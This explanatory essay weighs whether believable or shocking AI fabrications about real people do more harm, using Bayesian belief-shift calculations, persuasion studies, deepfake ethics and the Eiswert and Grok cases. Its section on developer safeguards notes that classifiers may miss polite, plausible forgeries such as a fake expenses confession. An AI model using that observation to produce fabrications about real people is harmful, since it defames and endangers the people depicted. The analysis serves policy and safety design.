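# Plausible and Shocking Fabrications about Real People: Which Do More Harm, and What AI Misuse Rules Should Look For

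## What counts as a fabrication about a real person, and how its harm can be measured

A fabrication about a real person is an invented text, image, audio clip or video that presents an identifiable person as having said, done or undergone something that did not happen. People forged letters and doctored photographs long before computers, but generative AI lets someone with no special skill do the same work in minutes. The companies that run these AI systems write rules about which requests the systems should decline. The best-known fakes are shocking, and often sexual. Others are ordinary enough for people to believe, and it is an open question whether these do more damage and whether the rules catch them.

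Two invented examples involve the same woman, the finance manager of a medium-sized charity. In the first, somebody uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of her and posts it online. In the second, somebody asks a chatbot for an email in her usual style, in which she admits to a colleague that she has been adding a little to her travel claims, and forwards it to the charity's trustees. Which fabrication harms her more depends a good deal on the audience. The picture humiliates her before friends, family and strangers, even if they all know a machine made it. The email wouldn't interest a stranger, but it may give the trustees grounds to dismiss her, though only if they believe it. Her sister might be horrified by the picture and unconcerned about the email, while her next employer might have the opposite reaction.

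### Terms

"Fabrication" describes the email better than the more familiar word "deepfake". Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, quotes the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which covers "image, audio or video content" that would falsely appear authentic, but not a plain-text email. Researchers also disagree about whether a deepfake has to deceive. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) lists some published definitions that require deception and others that also include non-deceptive content. "Fabrication" covers text, and it applies regardless of what the maker intended or how the audience reacts. It includes pictures that their makers openly label as fake and a good deal of harmless parody, so calling something a fabrication doesn't determine whether an AI system should refuse to make it.

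Plausibility is how likely an audience thought the claim was before seeing the fabrication, and it differs between audiences. Credibility is how true or authentic people judge the fabrication to be after seeing it. Belief shift is the change in the probability a person gives the claim from before seeing the fabrication to after. Suppose a trustee puts the chance that the finance manager pads her expenses at 10 per cent, then reads the email and puts it at 60. For that trustee the claim was not very plausible, the email is fairly credible, and the belief shift is 50 percentage points. If another trustee had long suspected her and started at 90 per cent, his estimate could rise by at most 10 points. So the claim an audience finds most plausible may not be the one that changes its beliefs most. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, expresses this precisely.

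People may distrust a video because they doubt the person in it or because they doubt the footage. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, analysed 601 people's written reactions to faked videos of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Those who distrusted the plausible video mostly thought Pelosi was insincere, while those who saw the implausible ones also questioned the footage. Doubting a person's sincerity does not protect her from a fake, because it leaves the footage unquestioned.

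It matters which of these quantities a study measures. *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment on faked and misleading videos of a politician, argues that researchers often measure credibility and overlook false beliefs and changed attitudes. To measure a shift, researchers have to ask the same question twice. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, participants rated a hospital on a slider from −5 to 5 before and after reading a news article about it. The researchers took the difference and counted it as negative when opinion moved in the opposite direction to the article's slant. Those sliders recorded attitudes, so a study of belief shift would instead ask how likely a claim is to be true. But asking people beforehand how likely it is that a named person takes bribes may plant the idea.

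Offensiveness is how much content disgusts, insults or shocks people, whether or not they believe it. Explicitness is how openly it shows sex, nudity or violence. Severity is how much damage the claim would do to the person it describes if people believed it. The expenses email has almost no offensiveness or explicitness, but considerable severity.

Severity and believability seem to be separable in practice. For *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge both for 600 false claims from Reddit posts about hurricanes and wildfires. (They call severity "harmfulness" and use "severity" for the two factors combined.) The annotators first judged whether a claim resembled ordinary disaster news. Then they assumed that people already believed it and judged what would follow. A false report that a hurricane had flooded Disney World was believable but of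 little consequence, while a story that the storm had exposed trafficking tunnels under the park was hard to believe but could do serious damage if believed. Agreement among the annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.66 to 0.71 for believability and from 0.62 to 0.76 for harmfulness. With some human-labelled examples in its prompt, the language model GPT-5.1 matched the majority label 91 per cent of the time on believability and 72 per cent on harmfulness. However, the claims were about disasters rather than named people, and the annotators were guessing what an audience would believe without asking the audience.

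### Plausibility and offensiveness are separate scales

Plausibility and shock are separate scales rather than opposite ends of one, so a fabrication can be high or low on each.

| | Not offensive | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible to its audience** | An email in which a finance manager admits to padded expenses | A pupil's written complaint that a teacher abused them |
| **Implausible to its audience** | An announcement that a town's mayor will personally pay every resident's rent | A video of the same mayor eating a neighbour's dog |

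The expenses email is a low-key fabrication, meaning that it is plausible to its audience and neither offensive nor explicit. A low-key fabrication can be harmless, such as an invented quotation in which the finance manager praises a local restaurant. A fabrication's place in the table can also change with its audience, because some people may find it plausible when others don't. The sexual picture of the finance manager is offensive to any audience, but old friends may dismiss it at once while people who have never met her take it for a leaked photograph.

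The false complaint against the teacher is both shocking and plausible, a combination the usual phrase obscures. Schools cannot dismiss such complaints, since some are true. In *When an Allegation Against an Educator Isn’t True*, advice from a Texas educators' association, Cain (2026) writes that an allegation can lead to an investigation, removal from the classroom, and even reports to the police or child protection services. All of this can begin before anyone has established what happened.

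In January 2024, a recording circulated in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to disparage Black students and Jewish people. Experts concluded that AI had generated it, and police said the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made it. According to The Banner, police said Darien was retaliating after Eiswert had begun to look into improper payments. One Instagram account that carried the clip had more than 340,000 followers. Education Week (2024) reported that the school's community was divided over whether the recording was real. The school received a flood of angry calls, and Newsday reports that police patrolled Eiswert's home in response to threats. Eiswert later sued, and K-12 Dive reports that his complaint alleges the district removed him from his post even though his union had passed on forensic experts' finding that the recording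 was fraudulent. The parties settled, and Eiswert now runs another school in the county. Darien entered a plea that acknowledged the evidence without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail.

The Eiswert recording was offensive, severe and believable to many, so we can't tell from his case whether a dull fake would have done him as much harm. Any comparison between an expenses email and an absurd video of a mayor has the same problem. The two differ in both plausibility and offensiveness, and either could explain a difference in harm. A fair test has to keep one of them constant.

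### A formula for keeping accounts

Some harm happens only if someone takes the fabrication as true, such as a lost job or a lost vote. This is belief-dependent harm. Belief-independent harm happens even if everyone knows the content is fake, as with sexual humiliation. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

harm = (people reached × average belief shift × severity) + belief-independent harm

"People reached" is the number who see or hear the fabrication. "Average belief shift" is the average change in how likely they think the claim is to be true, where 1 is a change from certain disbelief to certain belief. "Severity" is the damage to the person for each audience member who becomes fully convinced. Belief shift and severity both vary between audiences, and one convinced trustee can do damage that a thousand convinced strangers cannot, so harm has to be calculated for each audience separately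 and then added up.

In an example with invented figures, the email reaches five trustees and shifts their belief by 0.5 on average, with a severity of 40 arbitrary units for each fully convinced trustee. The harm from belief is 5 × 0.5 × 40 = 100, and the belief-independent harm is about nil. The sexual picture reaches 2,000 strangers and shifts their belief that she posed for it by 0.1 on average, with a severity of 0.05 for each fully convinced stranger, so the harm from belief is only 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 10. Her humiliation adds 150, which makes the picture worse than the email, at 160. If the trustees' average belief shift were 0.9, the email would be worse, at 180, so the ranking depends on quantities that would have to be measured.

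The first part of the formula has precedents. Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, estimated how many Twitter users were both exposed to a news story and likely to believe it. They grouped users by political ideology, multiplied the number exposed in each group by the share of survey respondents of that ideology who thought the story true, and added the results. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see a story that 40 per cent of liberals and 10 per cent of conservatives believe, the estimate is 50 likely believers. For 37 false or misleading stories, they counted more than 16.5 million potential exposures, of which about 5.8 million involved a likely believer. The exposure figure is an upper bound because it counts every follower of someone who shared a story as having seen it. Some likely believers may also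 have held the belief already, so counting them does not measure belief shifts.

Reach can outweigh every other factor in the product. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports on a study of vaccine posts by Allen, Watts and Rand. Per view, posts flagged as false put people off vaccination more than unflagged sceptical posts did. But the unflagged posts drew so many more views that they lowered the intention to vaccinate by 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 for the flagged posts. According to the paper, as quoted by VaccineNation, "impact arises from the interaction between exposure and persuasive influence."

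The second part of the formula also applies to fabrications that aren't sexual. PsyPost describes an experiment by Hameleers and three colleagues in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who realised that the videos were fake. A model based only on belief would leave out the loss of support among these viewers.

This formula is a way to keep track of the factors. Nobody has shown empirically that harm follows it, and it leaves things out. An average belief shift hides thresholds. A trustee whose belief moves from 10 to 40 per cent may do nothing, while one who moves from 40 to 70 may call for a dismissal, though both shifts are 30 points. The formula also omits time, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the reversibility of misinformation's effects among the factors that determine its severity. There may also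 be wrongs that are not harms. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that making a sexual deepfake wrongs its subject even if nobody else ever sees it and the subject never finds out, because the maker usurps that person's authority over their own likeness. Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will not share this intuition, but for those who do, the formula is incomplete.

### How developers limit misuse

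An AI developer starts with a written policy on what users may not do with the system, then puts it into effect through four layers. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that such arrangements are common across the industry, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's own version in some detail.

1. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests. The refusal criterion is the test that determines whether the system declines a request or answers it in a limited form.
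2. Misuse classifiers are models that read requests or outputs and flag those that fall into listed categories of harm. Anthropic runs several at once, each watching for a specific type. A flag can lead the system to add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, to stop it.
3. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately asking for the harmful outputs it is meant to withhold. Anthropic uses both its own staff and outsiders for this, and names fraud among the scenarios they may test.
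4. Action on accounts deals with patterns of violation by a user, through warnings or, in severe cases, termination.

Each layer depends on somebody's description of what to look for. A classifier for sexual content can find many signs of it in a request for the picture of the finance manager. A request for a short, polite email about travel claims looks like office work, and a classifier would have reason to flag it only under a category such as impersonation or fraud. Anthropic uses what its testers find to revise its policies, training and detection systems, so if no tester asks for a dull fabrication, all of these may share a weakness that nobody notices.

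### The question in testable form

The first question is whether a fabrication that its audience finds plausible does more harm than a shocking one about the same person, when both reach the same number of people and make equally severe claims. This comparison includes the harm that the shocking fabrication does regardless of whether people believe it. The second question is whether an AI system refuses shocking fabrications more often than plausible ones when testers request both kinds, matched for expected harm.

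There are three competing views on what misuse rules should look for. On the believability view, the main test is how likely the intended audience is to believe the fabrication, because a fake that convinces nobody won't lose its target a job or votes. On the explicitness and severity view, rules should look first at how openly sexual or violent the content is and how serious the accusation is, since a reviewer can see these in the request itself and some of the harm occurs even if nobody believes the fake. On the likely-consequences view, the test is what would probably happen to this particular person if this particular audience saw the fabrication. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) used roughly this test in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* to judge 112 suspected AI fakes. They found little or no potential for specific harm in 66 of them, in 24 cases because too few people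 believed the claim.

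## The case for judging harm by believability

The believability view is based on belief-dependent harm, which increases the more a fabrication changes what its audience believes. Under Bayes' rule, a consistent reasoner should change their beliefs very little in response to most shocking claims.

### The calculation

Suppose the trustees receive two fake recordings of the finance manager's voice, equally well made. In one, she admits to padding her travel claims. In the other, she admits to poisoning her predecessor. What a trustee should believe after hearing either recording depends on three numbers. The prior, p, is how likely the trustee thought the claim beforehand. The chance that such a recording would surface if the claim were true is a, and the chance that one would surface if the claim were false is f. The rule is:

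posterior = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the chance that the claim is true and a recording surfaces. The denominator adds the chance that the claim is false and a recording surfaces anyway. The posterior is therefore the share of such recordings the trustee should expect to be genuine.

Suppose a is 0.5 and f is 0.05 for both recordings, and the trustee's prior for the padded expenses is 0.2. Out of 1,000 finance managers under that much suspicion, 200 would be padding their claims, and genuine recordings of 100 of them would surface. Fake recordings of 40 of the 800 innocent managers would also surface. So 100 of the 140 recordings would be genuine, and the trustee's belief should rise from 0.2 to 0.71.

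If the prior for the poisoning is 0.001, 10 out of 10,000 managers would be poisoners. Genuine recordings of 5 of them would surface, along with about 500 fake recordings of the 9,990 innocent managers. Only 5 of about 505 recordings would be genuine, so the trustee's belief should rise to just 0.01.

The belief shift is 0.51 for the expenses claim and 0.009 for the poisoning claim. If both recordings reach the same trustees, the poisoning claim has to be about 58 times as severe as the expenses claim to do equal belief-dependent harm.

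That multiple depends heavily on the prior, which is hard to measure for very unlikely events. If the trustee's prior for the poisoning were 0.01, the claim would need to be only about six times as severe. The threshold for acting on a claim also matters. Trustees who act only on claims they think are more likely true than not would ignore a poisoning claim they considered 1 per cent likely, but schools act on much weaker suspicion when a pupil accuses a teacher of abuse.

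### Where the shift is largest

Bayes' rule also gives the prior at which belief shifts most. To find it, divide a by f to get the likelihood ratio, L, which measures how strongly the recording favours the claim. In the example L is 10. Substituting L into Bayes' rule gives the belief shift as a function of the prior:

shift = pL / (1 + (L − 1)p) − p

The shift is zero when p is 0 and again when p is 1, because nothing can move someone who is already certain. In between it rises to a single peak, where its slope is zero:

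L / (1 + (L − 1)p)² = 1

Taking square roots gives 1 + (L − 1)p = √L, and solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + √L). When L is 10, the shift is largest at a prior of about 0.24, which the recording raises to 0.76. The table shows the shift for other priors and how severe each claim would have to be to do as much belief-dependent harm as the expenses claim.

| Prior | Posterior | Belief shift | Severity needed (expenses claim = 1) |
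|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 5.8 |

A recording has about as little effect on the beliefs of a trustee who was already 90 per cent sure as on those of one who thought the claim had a 1-in-100 chance of being true. On this argument, the most dangerous fabrication is one that its audience finds unlikely but can easily imagine. However, the calculation leaves out a harm that doesn't depend on changing beliefs. Trustees who were already sure that the finance manager padded her claims may have lacked the evidence to dismiss her, and a fake recording would supply it.

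### Sensational reports can raise belief in deception

So far f has been the same for both recordings, which assumes that a trustee never asks where a false recording came from. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of a textbook on probability, the physicist E. T. Jaynes examined what happens when people do ask. Researchers had reported that Mrs Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 cards correctly in 37,100 attempts. Chance would have given about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. If chance and telepathy were the only explanations, Bayes' rule would make telepathy nearly certain.

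Jaynes remained unconvinced because the score had other possible explanations. The researchers might have recorded results wrongly or left out the days when Mrs Stewart did badly. She might have used a small mirror, or somebody might have invented the whole experiment. Jaynes called all of these "deception", and each could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could. The report could therefore make telepathy probable only for readers who already thought every kind of deception less likely than telepathy. For everyone else, a more astonishing score was stronger evidence of deception.

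The same reasoning applies to the recordings. Suppose a trustee thinks that, if the finance manager is innocent, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is trying to frame her. Suppose also that such a person would manage to release a recording half the time, and that no false recording would surface otherwise. This makes f equal to 0.05, as before. The poisoning recording mostly persuades the trustee that someone is trying to frame her. That belief rises from 0.10 to 0.99, while the belief that she is a poisoner rises to 0.01. The expenses recording raises the belief that someone is trying to frame her only from 0.08 to 0.29.

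Jaynes had met this problem in his own work. He and a doctoral student, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought other researchers would have believed a 50 per cent improvement at once, but they did not at first believe the true figure. The two won them over by publishing many worked analyses and giving away the software so that doubters could test it. A forger who accuses the finance manager of a small fraud avoids this disbelief.

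However, audiences differ in what they believe. Jaynes cites the mathematician Laplace, who wrote in the early nineteenth century that tales of miracles weaken belief among educated people but often strengthen it among the uneducated. Such differences make it hard to judge a fabrication by its believability, because a story that a moderator finds absurd may convince the people it is meant for.

Suspicion can also go too far. Jaynes wrote that even seeing an event on television could no longer convince people, because all the major US networks had faked some footage. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2017), in *ed jaynes outta control*, objected that Jaynes gave no evidence for this. He added that people who treat nearly all news as propaganda end up relying on whatever sounds good to them. In the formula, general distrust moves f closer to a. If f rises from 0.05 to 0.25, L falls from 10 to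 2, and the expenses recording raises belief only from 0.2 to 0.33. Both recordings become less convincing, but the poisoning claim would now have to be over 130 times as severe as the expenses claim to do equal harm.

### How a claim affects trust in its source

Jaynes described how a consistent reasoner should respond. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ordinary people also judge a source by what it claims. In one experiment, 131 people, mostly from mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, read short descriptions of a speaker and rated the speaker's reliability from 0 to 10. They then read a claim by that speaker and gave a second rating. Some participants read that one speaker, Michael, was a clinical nurse specialist, and others read that he was a drug addict. He recommended either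 plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough.

Expected claims raised the speakers' ratings by an average of 0.45 points. Unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.80 to 1.43. Participants had no proof that the unexpected claims were false, so surprise alone reduced their trust.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 online workers, expected claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.20, an inconclusive result because the interval ran from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. The claims may not have surprised the online workers enough. In a parallel experiment, other online workers rated the unexpected claims 4.31 out of 10 for convincingness before learning who had made them, compared with 2.96 in the Swedish sample.

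A further experiment, with 416 online workers, tested whether lost trust carries over to a speaker's next claim. Participants read two claims by the same speaker and rated only the second, which was neutral, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found it 0.64 points more convincing after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. But an expected first claim gave almost no advantage over no first claim (0.09 points, with an interval that included zero). This suggests that a shocking fabrication may make a forger's next one less credible, while an unsurprising fabrication may make the next one very little more credible.

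Collins and colleagues also measured how the source affected belief in the claim. Reliable speakers raised belief by 1.84 points in the Swedish sample and 2.23 among the online workers, whereas unreliable speakers lowered it by 0.72 and 1.73. People took an unreliable speaker's word as evidence for the opposite (an L below 1), so a fabrication from an account that its audience despises could in principle help the person it attacks. These experiments all used written claims about subjects such as cough remedies and horse races. They support the general mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be for a fake recording of a colleague.

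A forger can also try to overcome disbelief with repetition. The blogger bblais, in *Sometimes more testimony is worse*, analyzes repeated reports of miracles using a version of the same formula. If an audience treats several reports as independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three fake recordings with an L of 10 each would have a combined L of 1,000, enough to raise belief in the poisoning from 0.001 to 0.5. However, each debunked report makes the audience expect more false ones, which raises f. In bblais's model, repeated debunking eventually brings belief back to the prior. So repetition can make a shocking claim believable, but only while the audience thinks the reports are independent and nobody has exposed the earlier ones.

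### Experiments on message discrepancy

Long before generative AI, psychologists found a similar curve in experiments on persuasion. They studied discrepancy, the distance between the position a message argues for and the one its reader already holds. *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) reviews the early work, including a 1957 study by Hovland, Harvey and Sherif. They found that people changed their opinions most when a message was moderately far from their own view, and little when it was very close or very far. They explained this with social judgment theory, which holds that each person has a "latitude of acceptance", a range of positions they are willing to consider, and rejects messages that fall outside it.

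In 1960, however, Zimbardo found that opinion change kept growing with discrepancy in an experiment where participants believed the differing opinion came from a close friend. Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, tried to reconcile the two findings by varying both the source's credibility and the discrepancy. They reasoned that a reader can relieve the discomfort of disagreement by either changing their opinion or dismissing the source, and that a more credible source is harder to dismiss.

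The results fitted this account. With a moderately credible source, opinion change rose and then fell as discrepancy grew. With a highly credible source, it rose from small to moderate discrepancies and did not fall significantly after that.

Bochner and Insko suspected that these messages had not been extreme enough to discredit a good source. In 1966 they used messages that recommended anything from eight hours of sleep a night down to none. With the moderately credible source, opinion change again rose and then fell as the advice became more extreme. With the highly credible source, it rose linearly. According to Nemecek, opinion change dropped sharply at the most extreme recommendation even for this source, but the drop was not statistically significant.

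Huang (2020), in *The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change*, examined what causes the curve. In an experiment, 448 online workers read messages arguing for prison sentences of different lengths, and Huang compared four mathematical models of their responses. In the model that fit best, readers give a message less weight the further it seems from their own view. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader moves 50 per cent of the way towards a message 2 years from their own view, 30 per cent of the way towards one 4 years away, and 10 per cent of the way towards one 6 years away. The reader's opinion then changes by 1 year, 1.2 years and 0.6 years respectively, so the change rises and then falls as the distance grows.

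These experiments measured opinions about policy and advice, not beliefs about what a named person did, and how far a claim is from a reader's opinion is different from how unlikely the reader thought it was beforehand. Some of the work Nemecek reviews is closer to the case of fabricated quotations, because it concerns what people expect a particular speaker to say. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found in 1966 that speakers were more persuasive when they argued against their own interests. A convicted mobster who called for stronger law enforcement was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor who did the same. The finance manager's forged confession may be more persuasive for the same reason, since confessing goes against her interests.

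This effect seems to have a limit. In a study of statements about Watergate, Wood and Eagly found that people were more persuaded by a statement they didn't expect from its supposed source, but somewhat less so when the mismatch was extreme. They suggested that an extreme mismatch makes people question whether the source really said it. The poisoning confession invites this doubt far more than the expenses confession does.

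Extreme messages are usually also unexpected, so the effects of discrepancy and expectation are hard to separate. To test whether discrepancy has its own effect, Nemecek asked 183 students at a religious college about matters such as compulsory chapel attendance. The experiment varied discrepancy while holding constant how far the message departed from what students expected of its source. Nemecek had predicted that the effect of discrepancy would disappear, but it remained.

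### A realistic fake may act as a credible source

The results for highly credible sources weaken the case for judging harm by believability. If a fake video is so realistic that viewers feel they are watching the event themselves, they may treat it like a highly credible source. A more extreme claim may then change their views more.

Bayes' rule gives a similar result. A recording that seems impossible to fake has a very low f and therefore a high L. As L grows, the prior at which belief shifts most, 1/(1 + √L), falls towards zero: it is 0.24 when L is 10, 0.09 when L is 100 and 0.03 when L is 1,000. With an L of 1,000, the poisoning recording raises the trustee's belief from 0.001 to 0.5, and the claim needs to be only 1.6 times as severe as the expenses claim to do equal harm. Almost anyone would consider poisoning more severe than that, so the shocking fake now does more harm.

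The case for believability is therefore strongest when audiences treat a fabrication as middling evidence, as they might a forwarded email, a screenshot or a quotation in a post, and weakest for media they still think nobody can fake. Realism alone does not keep L high, because f depends on what the audience believes about forgery. A trustee who knows that anyone can clone a voice in minutes has less reason to trust a perfect recording than one who has never heard of voice cloning. The deepfake experiments discussed later test which kind of audience is more common.

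### Ordinary messages rarely make people suspicious

Bayes' rule assumes that the trustee considers whether the recording is false. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Timothy Levine argues that people usually don't. In his theory, people believe what others tell them, without even thinking of the possibility of a lie, until something makes them suspicious. Levine considers this sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without it. But it leaves people open to deception.

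Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, define a trigger as anything that prompts suspicion or turns existing suspicion into a judgment that a message is deceptive. A published fact-check can be a trigger. They cite decades of experiments in which people told truths from lies with 54 per cent accuracy, slightly better than guessing, and did worse than chance on the lies alone. Even this may overstate how well people do in daily life, because the participants knew they were looking for lies. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people who have no such prompt correctly believe honest messages but also believe lies.

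This strengthens the case for believability if shocking claims are more likely to act as triggers. A trustee will probably ask where a recording came from if it says a colleague is a poisoner, but may never ask about a polite email on travel claims, and so treats f as if it were zero. The posterior is then 1 whatever the prior was, and the shift for the expenses claim is 0.8 instead of 0.51. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and opens with students who used references that an AI system had invented. These references look like real ones, so nothing prompts the students to check them.

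The idea that shock acts as a trigger is inferred from the theory, and there are reasons for caution. Markowitz and colleagues point to research in which knowing that a speaker was a well-known politician did not make people question the speaker's honesty, so it is hard to guess in advance what will arouse suspicion. A dull email can also arouse suspicion for reasons unrelated to its content, for example if the trustees know that the person who forwarded it dislikes the finance manager. The theory also implies that asking people in an experiment whether a fabrication seems genuine is itself a trigger, so such experiments may underestimate how readily people would otherwise have believed a dull one.

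### Extending moderation to unremarkable falsehoods

If these arguments are right, misuse rules should cover unremarkable falsehoods about real people as well as shocking ones. This would include invented emails, meeting minutes, quotations and workplace complaints that contain nothing offensive but could harm the person if people believed them.

The rules should also cover fabrications that are partly true. Markowitz and colleagues note that false content usually comes mixed with truthful information, and accurate details can make a forgery much more convincing. Suppose the fake expenses recording mentions a trip to Leeds that the finance manager really took. If a genuine confession would certainly have mentioned the trip, but the trustee thinks only one forger in five would have known about it, f falls from 0.05 to 0.01. L then rises to 50, and the trustee's belief rises from 0.71 to 0.93.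 A moderator who treats accurate details as a reason for leniency would therefore be lenient towards some of the most harmful fabrications.

There is little direct evidence for this last point. Focaldata's *Misinformation in the Age of AI*, a white paper from a polling firm, reports that "truth-adjacent" claims are among the most effective at damaging charities and the healthcare sector. That finding is about whole sectors and may not apply to a single employee.

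Belief shifts most in the middle of the range, so a reviewer applying such rules would need to consider what the intended audience already thinks of the person as well as whether the fabrication sounds realistic. A request to fabricate the finance manager's expenses confession would deserve closer attention if her trustees had only faint doubts about her than if they had never trusted her.

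## The case for judging harm by explicitness and severity

If everyone who sees the sexual picture of the finance manager knows that a machine made it, the picture changes no one's beliefs, so judging harm by believability gives little reason to prevent it. People who judge harm by explicitness and severity focus on her humiliation. They argue that sexual fabrications harm people without fooling anyone, and that they exist in enormous numbers. They also argue that a reviewer can recognise explicit content by looking at it, and that refusing to make it rarely blocks legitimate uses.

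### Injury without deception

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call one form of this injury "virtual domination". A sexual deepfake invades a person's autonomy by showing them in sexual encounters they never agreed to. Rini and Cohen describe Reddit users who requested videos of particular actresses in particular acts as casually as people order pizza toppings, and who therefore knew the videos were fake.

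De Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that the injury is to a person's identity. Other people know us by our faces and voices, so we have a right to influence how realistic footage portrays us. On this view, a sexual deepfake made without consent wrongs its target even if nobody else sees it.

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, explains why two familiar legal ideas miss the wrong. Defamation involves making someone look depraved or ridiculous, but a sexual image of a child doesn't make the child look depraved. A violation of privacy involves intrusion, but a forger who starts from a public photograph finds out nothing about the subject's private life. (The legal scholar Danielle Citron does count sexual deepfakes as violations of "sexual privacy", because they take over a person's sexual identity even though the body is someone else's.)

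Benn's own answer is that making a sexual image requires separate consent. Someone who agrees to sex in a rented flat, for example, has not agreed to be filmed by a hidden camera there. Benn applies this requirement to any sexual image in which a real person is identifiable, and to any made from a real person's photograph, even if the result no longer looks like them.

Such accounts face a difficulty that philosophers call the "pervert's dilemma". Most people think it is permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about an acquaintance but wrong to make a sexual deepfake of her, even if nobody else could ever see it and she could never discover it. Yet it is hard to say how the two differ morally. On one proposed solution, they may not differ in isolation, but the practice of making sexual deepfakes is wrong because it degrades women as a group. If so, a reviewer who weighs each deepfake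 by its own effects will always miss this wrong, and a rule against the whole category makes more sense.

These arguments concern wrongs, and a wrong need not do much damage. As evidence of damage, Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, cites the case of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. In 2018, people circulated a fabricated pornographic video of Ayyub to punish her for her outspokenness. Few viewers believed it, but it set off a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Mahr also cites research in which survivors of image-based abuse described a violation similar to sexual assault, along with anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. Those survivors include victims of leaked genuine images, so the research does not isolate the effect of a picture that everyone knows is fake.

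A survey experiment comes closer to isolating it, though it measured onlookers' opinions. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) asked a representative sample of US adults about deepfakes made without consent. Labelling the deepfakes as fictional made non-sexual ones seem substantially less wrong to them, but not sexual ones. So the public appears to distinguish, roughly, between harm that depends on people believing the fabrication and harm that doesn't.

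But harm that doesn't depend on belief isn't always sexual. Rini and Cohen describe an "illocutionary harm", in which a fabrication forces its target to speak. They retell a legend, which they think is almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson wanted to accuse an opponent of having sex with pigs. When his campaign manager objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson replied that he only wanted to make the man deny it. In their updated version, a deepfake goes viral and the politician has to hold a press conference about it, even though most people realise it is probably fake.

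A fabrication with nothing degrading in it can also do harm that doesn't depend on anyone believing it. A fake might attribute to someone an opinion they hold but had kept private, so that they have to either lie about it or admit it. The finance manager, too, would have to answer questions about her travel claims even if the trustees doubted the email from the start. Explicitness is therefore a good sign of this kind of harm, but some fakes that cause it aren't explicit.

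De Ruiter's and Benn's arguments would also support different rules. De Ruiter's principle covers any realistic footage that its subject would object to, including a cloned voice admitting to padded expenses. It doesn't cover a forged email, which uses neither face nor voice. Benn singles out sexual images on the grounds that sex creates a special demand for consent. Making explicitness itself the test requires something like Benn's argument.

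### How common sexual fabrications are

Benn cites a count by the security company Deeptrace, which found in 2019 that 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornographic and that 99 per cent of those used women's faces. Mahr cites a 2023 survey by the technology blog Security Hero, which found that 98 per cent of deepfake videos were pornographic. These figures cover only deepfakes that researchers could find online. They would not include a forged email sent to five trustees, so they cannot show that sexual fabrications outnumber low-key ones.

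Surveys of victims avoid part of this problem. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. In another, published in 2025 by the American child-safety organisation Thorn, about 1 in 17 of the 1,200 respondents aged 13 to 20 said they had been victims. Neither survey could count people who never learned that a picture of them existed.

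### The Grok episode

The largest known episode began on 29 December 2025, when users of the social network X gained a feature for altering photographs of real people with Grok, a built-in chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to SpaceDaily, users typed prompts such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that they used ordinary internet photos of celebrities, politicians, other women and reportedly minors.

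The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. That is 65 per cent of the sample, which suggests that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in all, or 190 a minute. An estimated 23,000 of these appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds.

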